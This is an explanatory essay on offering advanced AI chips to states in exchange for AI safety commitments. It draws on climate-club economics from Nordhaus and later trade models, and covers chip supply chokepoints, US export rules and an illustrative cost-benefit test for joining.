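# Offering access to AI chips in exchange for safety commitments

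## What does it mean to offer computing power as a reward for safety?

Advanced AI systems need large amounts of computing power, or compute, which comes from data centres that hold thousands of specialised chips. A few companies design these chips, make them, or build the machines that make them, and most are based in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands or Japan. Several researchers have proposed that these countries' governments spread AI safety rules by letting chips go to states that accept the rules and withholding them from states that refuse.

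In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher who once worked at OpenAI, proposed letting states buy advanced chips if they regulated frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) and admitted inspectors from an international body. If a state without such chips wanted to build a large data centre but refused these terms, the members would keep the chips from it through export controls, the laws that require a government licence to send certain goods or services abroad. If it joined and then broke the rules, the members could expel it and cut off its supply. O'Keefe drew loosely on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Chips are the main reward, but he would also give poorer members subsidised use of AI models, reserved computing capacity or cash.

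### Why caution might need a reward

Safety rules burden the state that imposes them. Its companies spend time and money on tests, sometimes hold back a product, and may lose ground to foreign competitors. Much of the benefit goes to other countries, because neither an engineered pathogen nor an AI system that has escaped its operators' control would stop at a border. A proposal for an international safety research project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) treats AI safety as a public good, which governments and companies may underfund by default. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each actor gains when others invest in safety and would rather leave the investing to them, which is known as free-riding. O'Keefe points to a stronger temptation, since a state may loosen its own laws to attract capital and talent from stricter places.

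An example with invented numbers shows the trap. Suppose there are ten similar states, and each one that acts cautiously loses 3 units but lowers the world's risk by an amount worth 1 unit to every state, including itself. A state that acts alone loses 3 and gains 1, so it ends up 2 worse off. If all ten act, each loses 3 and gains 10, so each ends up 7 better off. But a state that drops out while the other nine continue gains 9 and loses nothing. Dropping out leaves a state 2 units better off than acting, however many of the others stay in.

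A club adds a benefit that members share and can withhold from everyone else. Chips can serve as this benefit because governments can refuse to ship them to a state, whereas every state gains from a safer world whether or not it joins. In the example, joining is worthwhile for a state if membership brings chips worth more than 2 units above its outside option, which is whatever it could get without joining, through smuggling, rented computing, rival suppliers or its own industry. The economist William Nordhaus worked out this reasoning for climate policy, with tariffs in place of chips. A government that thinks AI poses no danger would see no benefit in its own caution, so it would want more than 3 units' worth of chips before joining.

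### Telling a conditional offer from a refusal

Holding chips back from outsiders also limits what they can build. O'Keefe wants both effects, since an outsider with frontier AI and no rules could undo the benefits of the members' caution. Another government might want only the limit and withhold chips from a rival whatever the rival promises, a policy known as denial. Conditional access means supplying chips, chipmaking equipment or cloud computing to any state that meets stated terms, and only to those states. Some states go without under either policy, so a list of which states have chips isn't enough to tell which policy is in use.

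Three tests show whether chip access is a reward for safety. The first is whether the terms are published, so that a government can find out what it would have to do. The second is whether any state can meet them, or whether eligibility depends on alliance, ideology or geography. The third is whether a state that meets the terms then gets its chips.

*Chips for Peace* does only moderately well on these tests. O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to accept the package, but he leaves undecided whether only democracies may join. If so, an autocracy would be excluded however careful it is with AI. He also says the content of the safety standards is still an open question, so there are no terms to publish yet. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI, is firmer about supply.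 Chip sales within its member states would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members would be prohibited.

Other designs make the terms of the exchange less clear. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes export controls that would set the number of chips for each destination based on a combination of safety, geopolitical and developmental considerations. A buyer could not work out how many chips a new safety law would earn it unless regulators published how they weighed the three.

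US export rules show that a real policy can fall between the two kinds. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Officials judge each application on the strength of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A government therefore knows roughly what US officials want and can act on it, but they have not set a threshold or promised chips for meeting one. For Chinese companies the same rule is much closer to plain denial. It restricts what they can rent abroad because of where they or their ultimate parents are headquartered, and no safety measure changes that.

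### Safety commitments and security conditions

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) holds that the export control regime already makes access conditional. This is partly right, since BIS does look at how a buyer's government behaves, but the behaviour it looks at is how that government guards chips.

A security condition is a term of sale meant to prevent theft, resale or military use. A safety commitment is a promise about how AI is developed or used, such as testing, regulation or a limit on training. People easily confuse the two because both are conditions attached to chip shipments. But a data centre operator could check every customer, account for every chip and turn away every Chinese tenant, and still train a dangerous, untested model. A country with strict testing laws could also fail to stop chips being smuggled out through its ports.

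The November 2026 rule is almost entirely about security. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes checks on who owns a data centre's customers and a duty to seek permission if the use of the chips changes. Neither requirement affects how anyone tests a model. Governments can also ask for things unrelated to safety or security. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the United States supply partners with computing power below the frontier while keeping the most advanced training at home and in its closest allies. One stated aim of the plan, in CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), is to align "swing states" more closely with the United States. In return for the computing power, buyers would offer political alignment and well-guarded data centres.

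Security conditions can support safety commitments. Inspectors cannot check what a state does with its chips if they don't know where the chips are, and a thief who copies a tested model can strip out its safeguards. A safety bargain may therefore need security conditions, but those conditions alone don't make a deal a safety bargain.

### What the members could ask for

Demands on the buyer fall under three heads, and they differ a good deal in how much they take from it.

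Safety standards are the mildest commitment. In O'Keefe's version, developers would test frontier models for specific dangerous capabilities before release. The scheme would leave models without these capabilities to national law and set clear rules on whether and how developers could deploy models that had them. Each member would write the standards into its own law and monitor the largest users of cloud computing to identify the relevant developers. O'Keefe concedes that current methods for controlling AI behaviour may become less effective as systems take on work that people find hard to judge, so a state could meet the standards in full and still host an unsafe system.

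Verification means that others check whether a state or company keeps its promises. O'Keefe draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose experts carry out inspections, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and whose members assess one another. He also expects powerful members to use their intelligence services. A club could require verification alone and sell chips to any state that let outsiders see how the chips were being used. More often, verification would accompany another promise, and a secretive government may find the inspectors harder to accept than the promise.

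A training limit caps the computation that may go into one AI system, usually counted in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A state that accepts this limit as a condition for buying chips gives up part of their use, but its data centres can still run finished systems for users. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It relies on this distinction between training and running AI systems. Its notes allow chip production to continue because using the chips has large benefits, with monitoring to contain the danger. A state that wants AI for its hospitals and tax offices loses little under such a cap, but one that hopes to lead the field would have to give up its main ambition.

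### Who controls the supply

This works only if the members can exclude a buyer. To do that, they rely on chokepoints, which are steps in the supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that a buyer cannot bypass them.

The most advanced chips are made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines, and it needs a Dutch licence to export them. The draft treaty's notes recommend tighter limits on these machines than on chips. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a state could join the club, equip its factories, and then leave with an industry that keeps producing chips.

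O'Keefe put the share of advanced AI chips fabricated by Taiwan's TSMC at 90 percent in 2024. The company's share of all contract chipmaking, including older processes, was a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung followed with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC with 5.4 percent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Taiwan's government has jurisdiction over TSMC but shares control with Washington, which applies its export law to foreign factories that use American technology. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that under the November 2026 rule, chipmakers and packagers anywhere in the world need an American licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer lacks approved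 or authorised status.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor to feed it data quickly. Three firms dominate the market. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung took 50 and 33 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the American firm Micron took 18 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The total is 101, presumably because of rounding.) SK Hynix had held 58 percent a quarter earlier, but most of what it lost went to Samsung, so South Korea's combined share hardly changed. Since December 2024, US export rules have covered this memory too, including memory that foreign factories make with American technology.

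In chip design, too, the competition is inside one country. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for 62.5 percent of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google for 25.4 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. The research firm DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's share of units, which is a different measure, to fall to 33.1 percent in 2027 as cloud companies turn to their own designs, according to the Taiwanese news site udn's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. That fall would matter much less to a chip club than to Nvidia's shareholders, because Google, Amazon and AMD are American companies under the same export law, and TSMC supplies Nvidia's rivals as well as Nvidia.

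The last step is cloud rental, where a customer uses chips in someone else's data centre. The largest providers are American, but the country where a data centre stands also has authority over it. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how, until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in third countries, including in Southeast Asia. The sums were probably large. Nvidia reported that sales to Chinese customers made up only 2.2 percent of its revenue, but a DIGITIMES analyst, in the udn article, estimated that China accounted for 15 to 25 percent of the company's data-centre business once smuggling, Chinese-built data centres abroad and rental were counted.

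The American rule now requires a licence when chips go to a data centre that rents such companies more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It can also apply to chips already installed if the owner later starts renting to restricted customers. A chip club would need a similar rule, because if members sold chips only to one another but rented them to anybody, outsiders could get much of the reward without joining. The draft treaty would at first let non-members rent under monitoring, and its notes suggest a ban if that proves too loose.

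The United States has some legal control over nearly every step of the chip supply chain, but it doesn't fully control the chain. To control the supply dependably, a club would need to include the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, or use American law to bind them from outside. O'Keefe prefers including them, with procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the strongest members.

### A threat to stop selling

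Members of the carbon club put a tariff on what outsiders sell them, while a chip club would threaten to stop selling chips to outsiders.

AI policy has a version of the buyers' threat. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests an international body to certify whether each jurisdiction meets agreed standards. Under the plan in the full report, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, says this system could give other states a powerful incentive to sign if leading AI powers like the United States and China adopted it.

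Members have some selfish reason to carry out a threatened tariff, because it brings in revenue and protects their domestic producers. Refusing to sell chips loses revenue for their own companies, which will lobby against it. The outsider also has different options in each case. An exporter that faces a tariff in a large market has to find other customers, which it cannot create itself. A state that cannot buy chips can try to make them, and the refusal gives it a reason to start. China has put close to $100 billion into its semiconductor industry through one state fund, according to CNAS. A refusal to sell loses its force once the outsider can supply itself, whereas a tariff can remain effective for as long as the outsider wants to trade.

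## How does a carbon club make joining worthwhile?

A carbon club is a group of countries that agree to charge at least a set price per ton of carbon dioxide their economies emit, and that put a tariff on goods from countries that don't. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) is the best-known proposal for one. It followed the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty that had no penalty for staying out and that the United States never ratified. No treaty can bind a state without its consent, so Nordhaus looked for terms that governments would accept out of self-interest. Each member could use a tax or tradable permits, as long as its carbon price reached the agreed level, such as $25 a ton.

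Nordhaus took four conditions for a successful club from an economic theory whose examples range from golf courses to military alliances. Members must share a public good or something similar, and each must benefit even after paying its dues. They must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves, and no member should want to leave. A climate treaty alone does not meet the exclusion condition, so the tariff penalises outsiders by making it more expensive to sell in members' markets.

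### Why countries acting alone do too little

A country's welfare, in Nordhaus's simplest model, is its income, minus what it spends on cutting emissions, minus the climate damage it suffers:

W = θQ − αμ²θQ − γθE

Q is world output and θ is the country's share of it. The country cuts a fraction μ of its emissions, and α sets how expensive the cuts are. Because μ is squared, each further cut costs more than the one before. E is world emissions, and γ is the damage that one more ton does to the world, of which this country bears the share θ. In the model, countries differ only in size, which keeps the algebra short.

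Suppose γ, the global damage per ton of emissions, is $25, and a country produces a tenth of world output. Cutting a ton spares the world $25 of damage but spares the country only $2.50, so the country stops cutting once the next ton would cost more than $2.50. In general, a country acting alone sets a carbon price of θγ, where θ is its share of world output. If ten equal countries each do this, their carbon price is 10 percent of the efficient price, the $25 they would choose if each counted the harm to the others.

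When countries differ in size, the average price is γ times the sum of their squared shares. That sum is about 12 percent for the world's actual economies. An earlier, more detailed model of his, with 12 regions and many time periods, gave 11 percent.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Two countries can improve on this if each counts the damage its emissions do to the other and doubles its carbon price. Nordhaus found that when countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable, so the group doesn't grow to include everyone.

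His equation shows why. Let one unit be the net gain a lone country gets from its own cuts. Each member of a coalition of m countries gets m² units from the coalition's cuts, after paying for its own. If a member leaves, the others lower their carbon price somewhat because they have one fewer country to consider, and the leaver gets 2(m − 1)² + 1 units. In a pair, staying is worth 4 units and leaving 3. In a group of three, both are worth 9. In a group of four, staying is worth 16 and leaving 19, so a member leaves. If ten countries all cooperated, each would get 100 units, compared with 19 if all acted alone, but a country that left would get 163. Ten such countries end up in five pairs, with a carbon price one-fifth of the efficient level.

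Members could threaten to abandon their own emissions cuts if anyone left, but carrying out that threat would hurt them too. Nordhaus compares such punishments to a doomsday device. A tariff is different because it penalizes countries through trade, which is outside the climate bargain. Nordhaus cites the economist Scott Barrett, who reviewed existing treaties on global public goods and found very few that had pushed countries much beyond what they would have done anyway. Those few relied on similar outside penalties.

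### The American decision, with and without a tariff

The penalty is a flat percentage duty on everything a non-member sells to members, whatever its carbon content. A duty on carbon content alone would miss most emissions. For example, American coal-fired power stations emit a lot of carbon, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity.

Nordhaus gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club that requires a carbon price of $25 a ton and includes all the other high-income countries. The amounts are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

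| | Joins | Stays out | Difference from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.6 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| **Total with no tariff** | −1.2 | 7.0 | **−8.2** |
| Trade effect of a 4% tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 | 52.3 |
| **Total with a 4% tariff** | 35.5 | −8.6 | **44.1** |

Without a tariff, the United States would spend another $11.6 billion on emission cuts if it joined and get back $3.4 billion in lower climate damage at home, because the rest of the benefit goes abroad. It would therefore be $8.2 billion better off staying out. A 4 percent tariff on imports from non-members adds trade gains and losses to those amounts. The United States would lose $15.6 billion from the tariff if it stayed out, mainly because its exports would fetch lower prices, and gain $36.7 billion if it joined, by taxing imports from the countries still outside.

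Most of the reward in this example is therefore income from taxing others. The United States would join even without that income, because the $15.6 billion penalty for staying out exceeds the $8.2 billion cost of the carbon price, but its gain from joining would shrink from $44.1 billion to $7.4 billion. The income also shrinks as the club grows, and disappears once there are no outsiders left to tax. In a related calculation with a 2 percent tariff, Nordhaus found that the United States would gain $23 billion as the only member and lose $10 billion as the only outsider. Early members would join largely for the tariff gains, and late ones to escape the penalty. The last country to join could face a close decision, because the $10 billion penalty is not much more than the $8.2 billion cost of the carbon price.

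A 2 percent tariff is also roughly in proportion to the harm a country does by staying out. If the United States stayed out, it would emit about 800 million more tons a year and do about $16 billion of damage to other countries.

### What happened when every region could choose

The full model divides the world into 15 regions, some single countries and others groups such as Latin America, and uses 2011 data on output, emissions and trade. Nordhaus combined four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) with eleven tariffs, from zero to 10 percent, to make 44 versions of the club. In each, he assumed that a ton of emissions did damage equal to the club's carbon price. A program picked regions at random, switched them in or out, and kept the change if all the switched regions gained. He called a club stable when no region or group of regions could do better by switching.

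No region joined at any carbon price when the tariff was zero. When the simulation started with a coalition of the countries that had accepted binding limits under Kyoto, again without penalties, the coalition collapsed every time.

At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, most or all regions joined even at very low tariffs, and tariffs of 3 percent or more secured all the possible gains from cooperation. (In his conclusion, he puts the threshold at 2 percent.) At $50, it took a tariff of 5 percent to secure nearly all of them. If every region joined, world emissions would fall by 18 percent at $25 and by 36 percent at $50. The tariffs did little damage. With a $50 price and a 6 percent tariff, two regions stayed out, and the club produced gains of $228 billion a year, against $0.7 billion of lost trade efficiency.

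Some regions were much easier to recruit than others. Across the 40 versions with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 percent and the European Union in 83 percent, but China joined in 63 percent, India in 53 percent and South Africa in 45 percent. Joining costs more for regions that emit a lot of carbon for the size of their economies, and a tariff does less harm to regions that trade little.

### Asking too much empties the club

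When the club required a carbon price of $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring every region in, and at mid-range tariffs the average global carbon price was lower than when the club required $50.

A higher carbon price raises the cost of joining the club but not the penalty for staying out. If a ton of emissions does $25 of damage, a large country that bears a tenth of the world's damage would set a carbon price of $2.50 on its own and has to raise it to $25 to join. If the damage is $100 a ton, the country has to go from $10 to $100. That gap is four times as wide, and because costs rise with the square of the emissions cut, the net cost of joining is about sixteen times as high. For the United States, it would rise from $8.2 billion to about $131 billion, far more than the $52.3 billion penalty that a 4 percent tariff imposes for staying out. Each refusal then makes others more likely,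 because it leaves fewer members to levy the tariff and so lowers the penalty for the next country.

Governments would also disagree about the right carbon price. Nordhaus calculated that if each ton of emissions did $25 of global damage and the tariff was 5 percent, South Africa would do best with a club price of $9 a ton, China with $14, the United States with $28 and the European Union with $38. Every region still preferred a weak club to none.

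A chip club would run into the same limit. Chips are worth the same to a buyer whether the club asks for a safety test or a halt to frontier training. As it demands more, the club will start to lose buyers, probably beginning with the states that have the most ambitious AI programmes.

### Retaliation, and the profit from tariffs

These results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus supposes that governments would amend trade law to permit the penalty and forbid retaliation. Amending it would be slow at best. According to Mavroidis and Tarr's *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, the two amendments the World Trade Organization (WTO) has passed took about twenty years to become law. A government that thought the penalty illegitimate might retaliate even if the rules forbade it, and members would then lose export sales.

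The other assumption is that members profit from levying small tariffs. When a large economy taxes imports, foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers there, so the country pays them less and also collects revenue. In the model, a 1 percent American tariff on Chinese goods raises US income by 0.100 percent and lowers China's by 0.018 percent. The US gain looks too large, because the American economy was bigger than China's in 2011, so the United States would gain more than five times as many dollars as China lost. But Nordhaus varied the most profitable tariff rate over a sixfold range and found almost no effect on the outcome, which suggests that the exact size of the gain matters little.

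Whether the members gain at all matters much more. He contrasts his tariff with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which would probably hurt both sides by raising energy prices in Europe. Refusing to sell chips also costs the members money, so it would be harder for a chip club to penalise outsiders cheaply.

In the model, damage also rises steadily with each ton emitted. Nordhaus notes that if there were a catastrophic threshold, several different combinations of countries might each be able to keep the world below it, and a club that could survive one country leaving might not survive several joining or leaving. Some of the dangers that motivate the chip proposals, such as an engineered pathogen, look more like a threshold than like steady damage.

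### Later tests

The 2015 model covers a single period, although an efficient carbon price normally rises over time. Nordhaus left that problem for later research and returned to it in 2021 with a dynamic model. The single-period results already suggest that a rising price makes the club harder to hold together. A tariff that works at a carbon price of $25 fails at $100, so members who plan to raise the price must also raise the tariff or find cheaper ways to cut emissions.

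Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) take retaliation into account in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*. They built a model of world trade with 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, using data for 2014, and compared two ways of using trade taxes to address climate change.

In the first, there is no club, and each government sets the carbon and trade taxes that suit its own country best. These include a charge on the carbon in imports, which does not fall if the exporting country adopts a carbon price. Adding these border taxes to domestic carbon taxes cut world emissions by a further 1.3 percent. The best possible global carbon price would have cut them by a further 37.6 percent, so the border taxes achieved only 3.4 percent of what cooperation could.

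Farrokhi and Lashkaripour give three reasons for the poor result. An exporting firm gains nothing by cutting its emissions, because the charge depends on the average for its industry and country. Much of the world's carbon comes from goods and services that never cross a border. And when the taxed countries burn less fuel, its price falls and other countries burn more. The European Union began to phase in a border tax in 2026. It should partly avoid the first problem, since it aims to measure individual firms' emissions where it can, and it deducts carbon taxes already paid abroad.

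The second use is a club, in which a few founders move first and the other countries then decide whether to join. Members trade freely with one another and impose the trade taxes on outsiders that benefit members most. Outsiders respond with the taxes that are best for them. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join. The last column compares the resulting cut in emissions with the 41 percent cut that the best global carbon price would achieve.

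| Founders | Highest price at which all join | Cut in world emissions | Share of the best possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

Even the weakest of these clubs achieves nearly ten times as much as the border taxes did. A country outside the club can end the penalty by changing its own policy, so its government has a reason to change it, whereas the border tax stays in place whatever that government does. Conditional access to chips also gives a government a reason to change its policy, while denying it chips whatever it does gives it none.

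The choice of founders matters almost as much. A club founded by the European Union and the United States first draws in close trading partners such as Canada and Turkey, whose membership adds to the pressure on other countries to join. China joins late, and Australia and India join last. If the founders require a carbon price above $53, some countries stay out.

In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, retaliation does not destroy the club, but the penalties are heavier than the ones Nordhaus tried. Import and export taxes together come to about 17 percent on the median product outside energy, before any charge for carbon. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also assume that leaving damages a country's reputation, more so when the club is large, though they checked that no country would gain by leaving the final club even without that damage. They kept the assumption that penalties benefit the members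 that impose them, since each member levies the taxes that are best for itself. Neither study therefore tests a penalty that costs the members money from the start, as a refused chip sale does.

### Terms fitted to each country

A single carbon price has very uneven effects. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that the best global price, without compensation, would raise welfare (counting climate damage) by about 21 percent in Africa and 11 percent in India, but lower it by 1.3 percent in the United States and 2.7 percent in Indonesia. In principle, the winners could compensate the losers and leave everyone better off.

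Nordhaus kept such payments out of his club because he thought they would break it up. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally, and any two can change the split. Two of them could take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then offer one of those two a better deal, so no split is ever final. Nordhaus would excuse very poor countries from full membership, but he wanted a single carbon price for the others, partly because it leaves only one number to negotiate.

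Several recent designs vary the terms. Mavroidis and Tarr keep the penalties, including a surcharge of up to 10 percent on most imports from non-members, but drop the common carbon price. Members would instead commit to net-zero emissions by 2050 and choose their own methods. Developing countries with low emissions would have until 2055, and those with low emissions per person could draw on a fund that richer countries pay into, but only if they joined. The largest emitters would get no extra time. Mavroidis and Tarr designed the plan to fit existing WTO law, but they concede that it raises unsettled legal questions and may need the United States to take part or at least not retaliate.

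Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2026), in *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, also make market access depend on carbon pricing. They find that the countries that benefit most from trade agreements generate more trade-related emissions, so the threat of losing access is strongest for roughly the countries whose emissions most need cutting. But consumers elsewhere bear part of the burden of a country's carbon tax through higher prices, and they argue that the agreement may have to redistribute money to offset this.

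Ferguson, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2026), in *Carbon Taxes, Carbon Border Adjustments, and the World Trade Organization*, differ most from Nordhaus. Instead of harsh trade penalties, they look for measures that would respect existing trade agreements. They would counter free-riding with payments between countries or a different carbon tax for each country. They would use border charges only to stop polluting production from moving to countries with laxer rules.

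Tailored terms, unlike a uniform price, give governments a reason to exaggerate what compliance would cost them, since a higher claimed cost can earn a larger payment or a lower tax. Each government also knows its own costs better than its partners do. Negotiators who cannot tell which claims are true may end up offering everyone the same terms.

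## When would a country accept safety rules to get chips?

A country gains from accepting safety rules in exchange for chips if the benefit of the chips, compared with its best alternative, outweighs the burden of the rules. But it could follow the rules and still lose its supply, so the test below includes that risk. The test is an original illustration, not a published model, and all its figures are invented.

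### A test for joining

The test uses five quantities:

- V is what the best chips are worth to the country each year, over and above the next best it could buy or make.
- p is the share of V that exclusion really removes. Smuggling and rented computing lower it.
- C is the yearly cost of obeying the club's rules.
- r is the chance that a member loses its supply even though it has kept the rules.
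- L is the extra loss if that happens, such as half-built data centres and broken contracts with tenants.

A country outside the club keeps (1 − p)V. A member gets the whole of V while the supply lasts. If the supply stops, the member falls back on the same (1 − p)V as an outsider and loses L as well. It pays C in either case. Subtracting the outsider's position from the member's expected position shows that joining pays if

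(1 − r)pV − rL > C

Take a country for which V and L are each $10 billion and C is $1 billion.

| Share of value that exclusion removes (p) | Chance of losing supply anyway (r) | Left side, $bn | Cost of obeying, $bn | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 1 | Joins |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | Stays out |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 2.35 | 1 | Joins |

In the second row, smugglers and rival suppliers have reduced the harm of exclusion, so the country no longer joins. In the last row, it joins again with no reduction in smuggling, because members can now rely on their supply. An unreliable supplier weakens its own offer in two ways, since a higher r makes the benefit less likely and the loss more likely. Even with p at 0.7, this country would stay out if r rose above about 0.35.

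The test leaves out any benefit the country sees in being cautious about AI. A government that fears AI can subtract that benefit from C. If the club asks for a limit on training, C should also include the value of the chip uses that the limit rules out.

Both V and p change over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile, so a country cannot join for a year, stock up and leave. But better software reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. CNAS reports that this requirement halves every eight months, so it falls to an eighth after two years. Exclusion therefore hurts a country less over time if it would be content with today's capabilities, but it still hurts one that wants to lead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further, concluding that export restrictions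 on compute can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities but cannot contain them permanently.

### Losing access while obeying the rules

Nobody can measure r directly, but a recent case suggests it is above zero even for friendly states. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

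The directive covered models rather than chips. A chip already in a data centre keeps working when a licence ends, so a country would probably lose access more slowly. But the US has also changed its policy on chips. According to CNAS, the US government announced caps on exports of computing power to most of the world in January 2025 and had rescinded them by July.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise states that depend on foreign AI to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a hedge. In the test, a guarantee lowers r if the buyer believes it. Keeping open-weight models lowers L, because a country that loses its supply can fall back on them. It may also lower p, because a country that is happy with open models gives up less by staying out.

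### Four kinds of outsider

The next table applies the test to four kinds of country, again with invented figures in billions of dollars a year.

| Country | V | p | r | L | Left side | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with no frontier developer | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.05 | Joins |
| Gulf state building large data centres | 10 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 20 | 1.6 | 1 | Joins, narrowly |
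| Ally that supplies chipmaking inputs | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 | 2.1 | 3 | Stays out |
| Rival with its own chip industry | 50 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 10 | Stays out |

**A buyer with no frontier developer** wants chips for its universities, banks and ministries. Rules on frontier AI would require little more than a new law and a small regulator, because no company there builds such systems. The buyer would join even if exclusion removed only an eighth of the chips' value. The main way to lose it is to let outsiders rent freely from members' data centres, which would bring p close to zero.

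**A Gulf state** has far more at stake. CNAS describes a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and a Saudi deal that includes more than $80 billion of cross-border AI investment. This makes L large, so the decision depends mostly on whether the state trusts its supplier. In the table, raising r from 0.2 to 0.25 is enough to make the state decline. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which had no effective regulation of frontier AI in 2025, could resent limits on their access. They would have reason to ask for guaranteed deliveries before they passed any laws.

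**An ally that supplies chipmaking inputs**, such as the Netherlands or Japan, is hard to exclude because the other members need its machines and materials. That keeps both p and r low. Unusually, most of its cost C is lost sales, because the club would also ask it to turn away its own customers. Access to chips is a weak incentive for such a country, which is more likely to want compensation and a say in the rules.

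The ally's decision also affects everyone else's. If it stays out and keeps selling, outsiders can buy from it, and p falls for all of them. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses a simple model to show that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each government's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. For example, Dutch restraint will help to exclude the outsider if Japan also holds back its equipment, but will mostly hand orders to Japanese companies if Japan keeps selling.

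Taiwan is a special case because few governments recognise it as a state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that Taiwan's delicate position complicates any treaty.

**A rival with its own chip industry** currently means China. The best chips would be worth a great deal to China, but it loses less and less by being excluded from them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a think-tank report that Chinese companies are redesigning their products to avoid American components, which threatens to make export controls a weaker barrier in the long term. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions that the United States has also allowed Nvidia's H200 chips to be shipped to China under certain conditions. This lowers the value of the American offer, because chips that China can already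 buy without a safety commitment cannot be a reward for making one.

Distrust reduces the incentive to accept the rules even more. With r at 0.5, the left side of the test is zero, so this rival would refuse even if obeying the rules were free. With r at 0.1, the left side would be $16 billion, and the rival would accept rules that cost it $10 billion.

A demand to stop frontier training would cost far more than that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries that each choose between a moratorium and a race, where racing alone improves a country's odds of winning. Suppose the two are evenly matched and the model's constant for the advantage of racing is 1. If one country pauses while the other races, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 27 percent. If leadership in AI were worth $200 billion a year, the expected loss would be about $46 billion. Perfectly reliable chips would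 be worth only $20 billion to the rival in the table.

If both countries pause, the odds go back to 50 percent and most of that loss disappears. How much a supplier must offer a rival to hold back therefore depends heavily on whether the supplier holds back too, and a chip offer from a country that keeps racing is unlikely to be enough. Fear of the technology could give a country further reason to pause when chips are not enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two competing firms, finds that greater danger, faster progress in safety and more patience each favour pausing. But racing remains a stable outcome in that model even when safety advances almost as fast as development can.

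### The easiest recruits may add little safety

Countries that don't build frontier AI are the most willing to accept rules on it, because they give up the least. But the rules would also reduce risk the least in those countries. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems is in the United States and China, so an agreement with every other country would cover only about a tenth of it.

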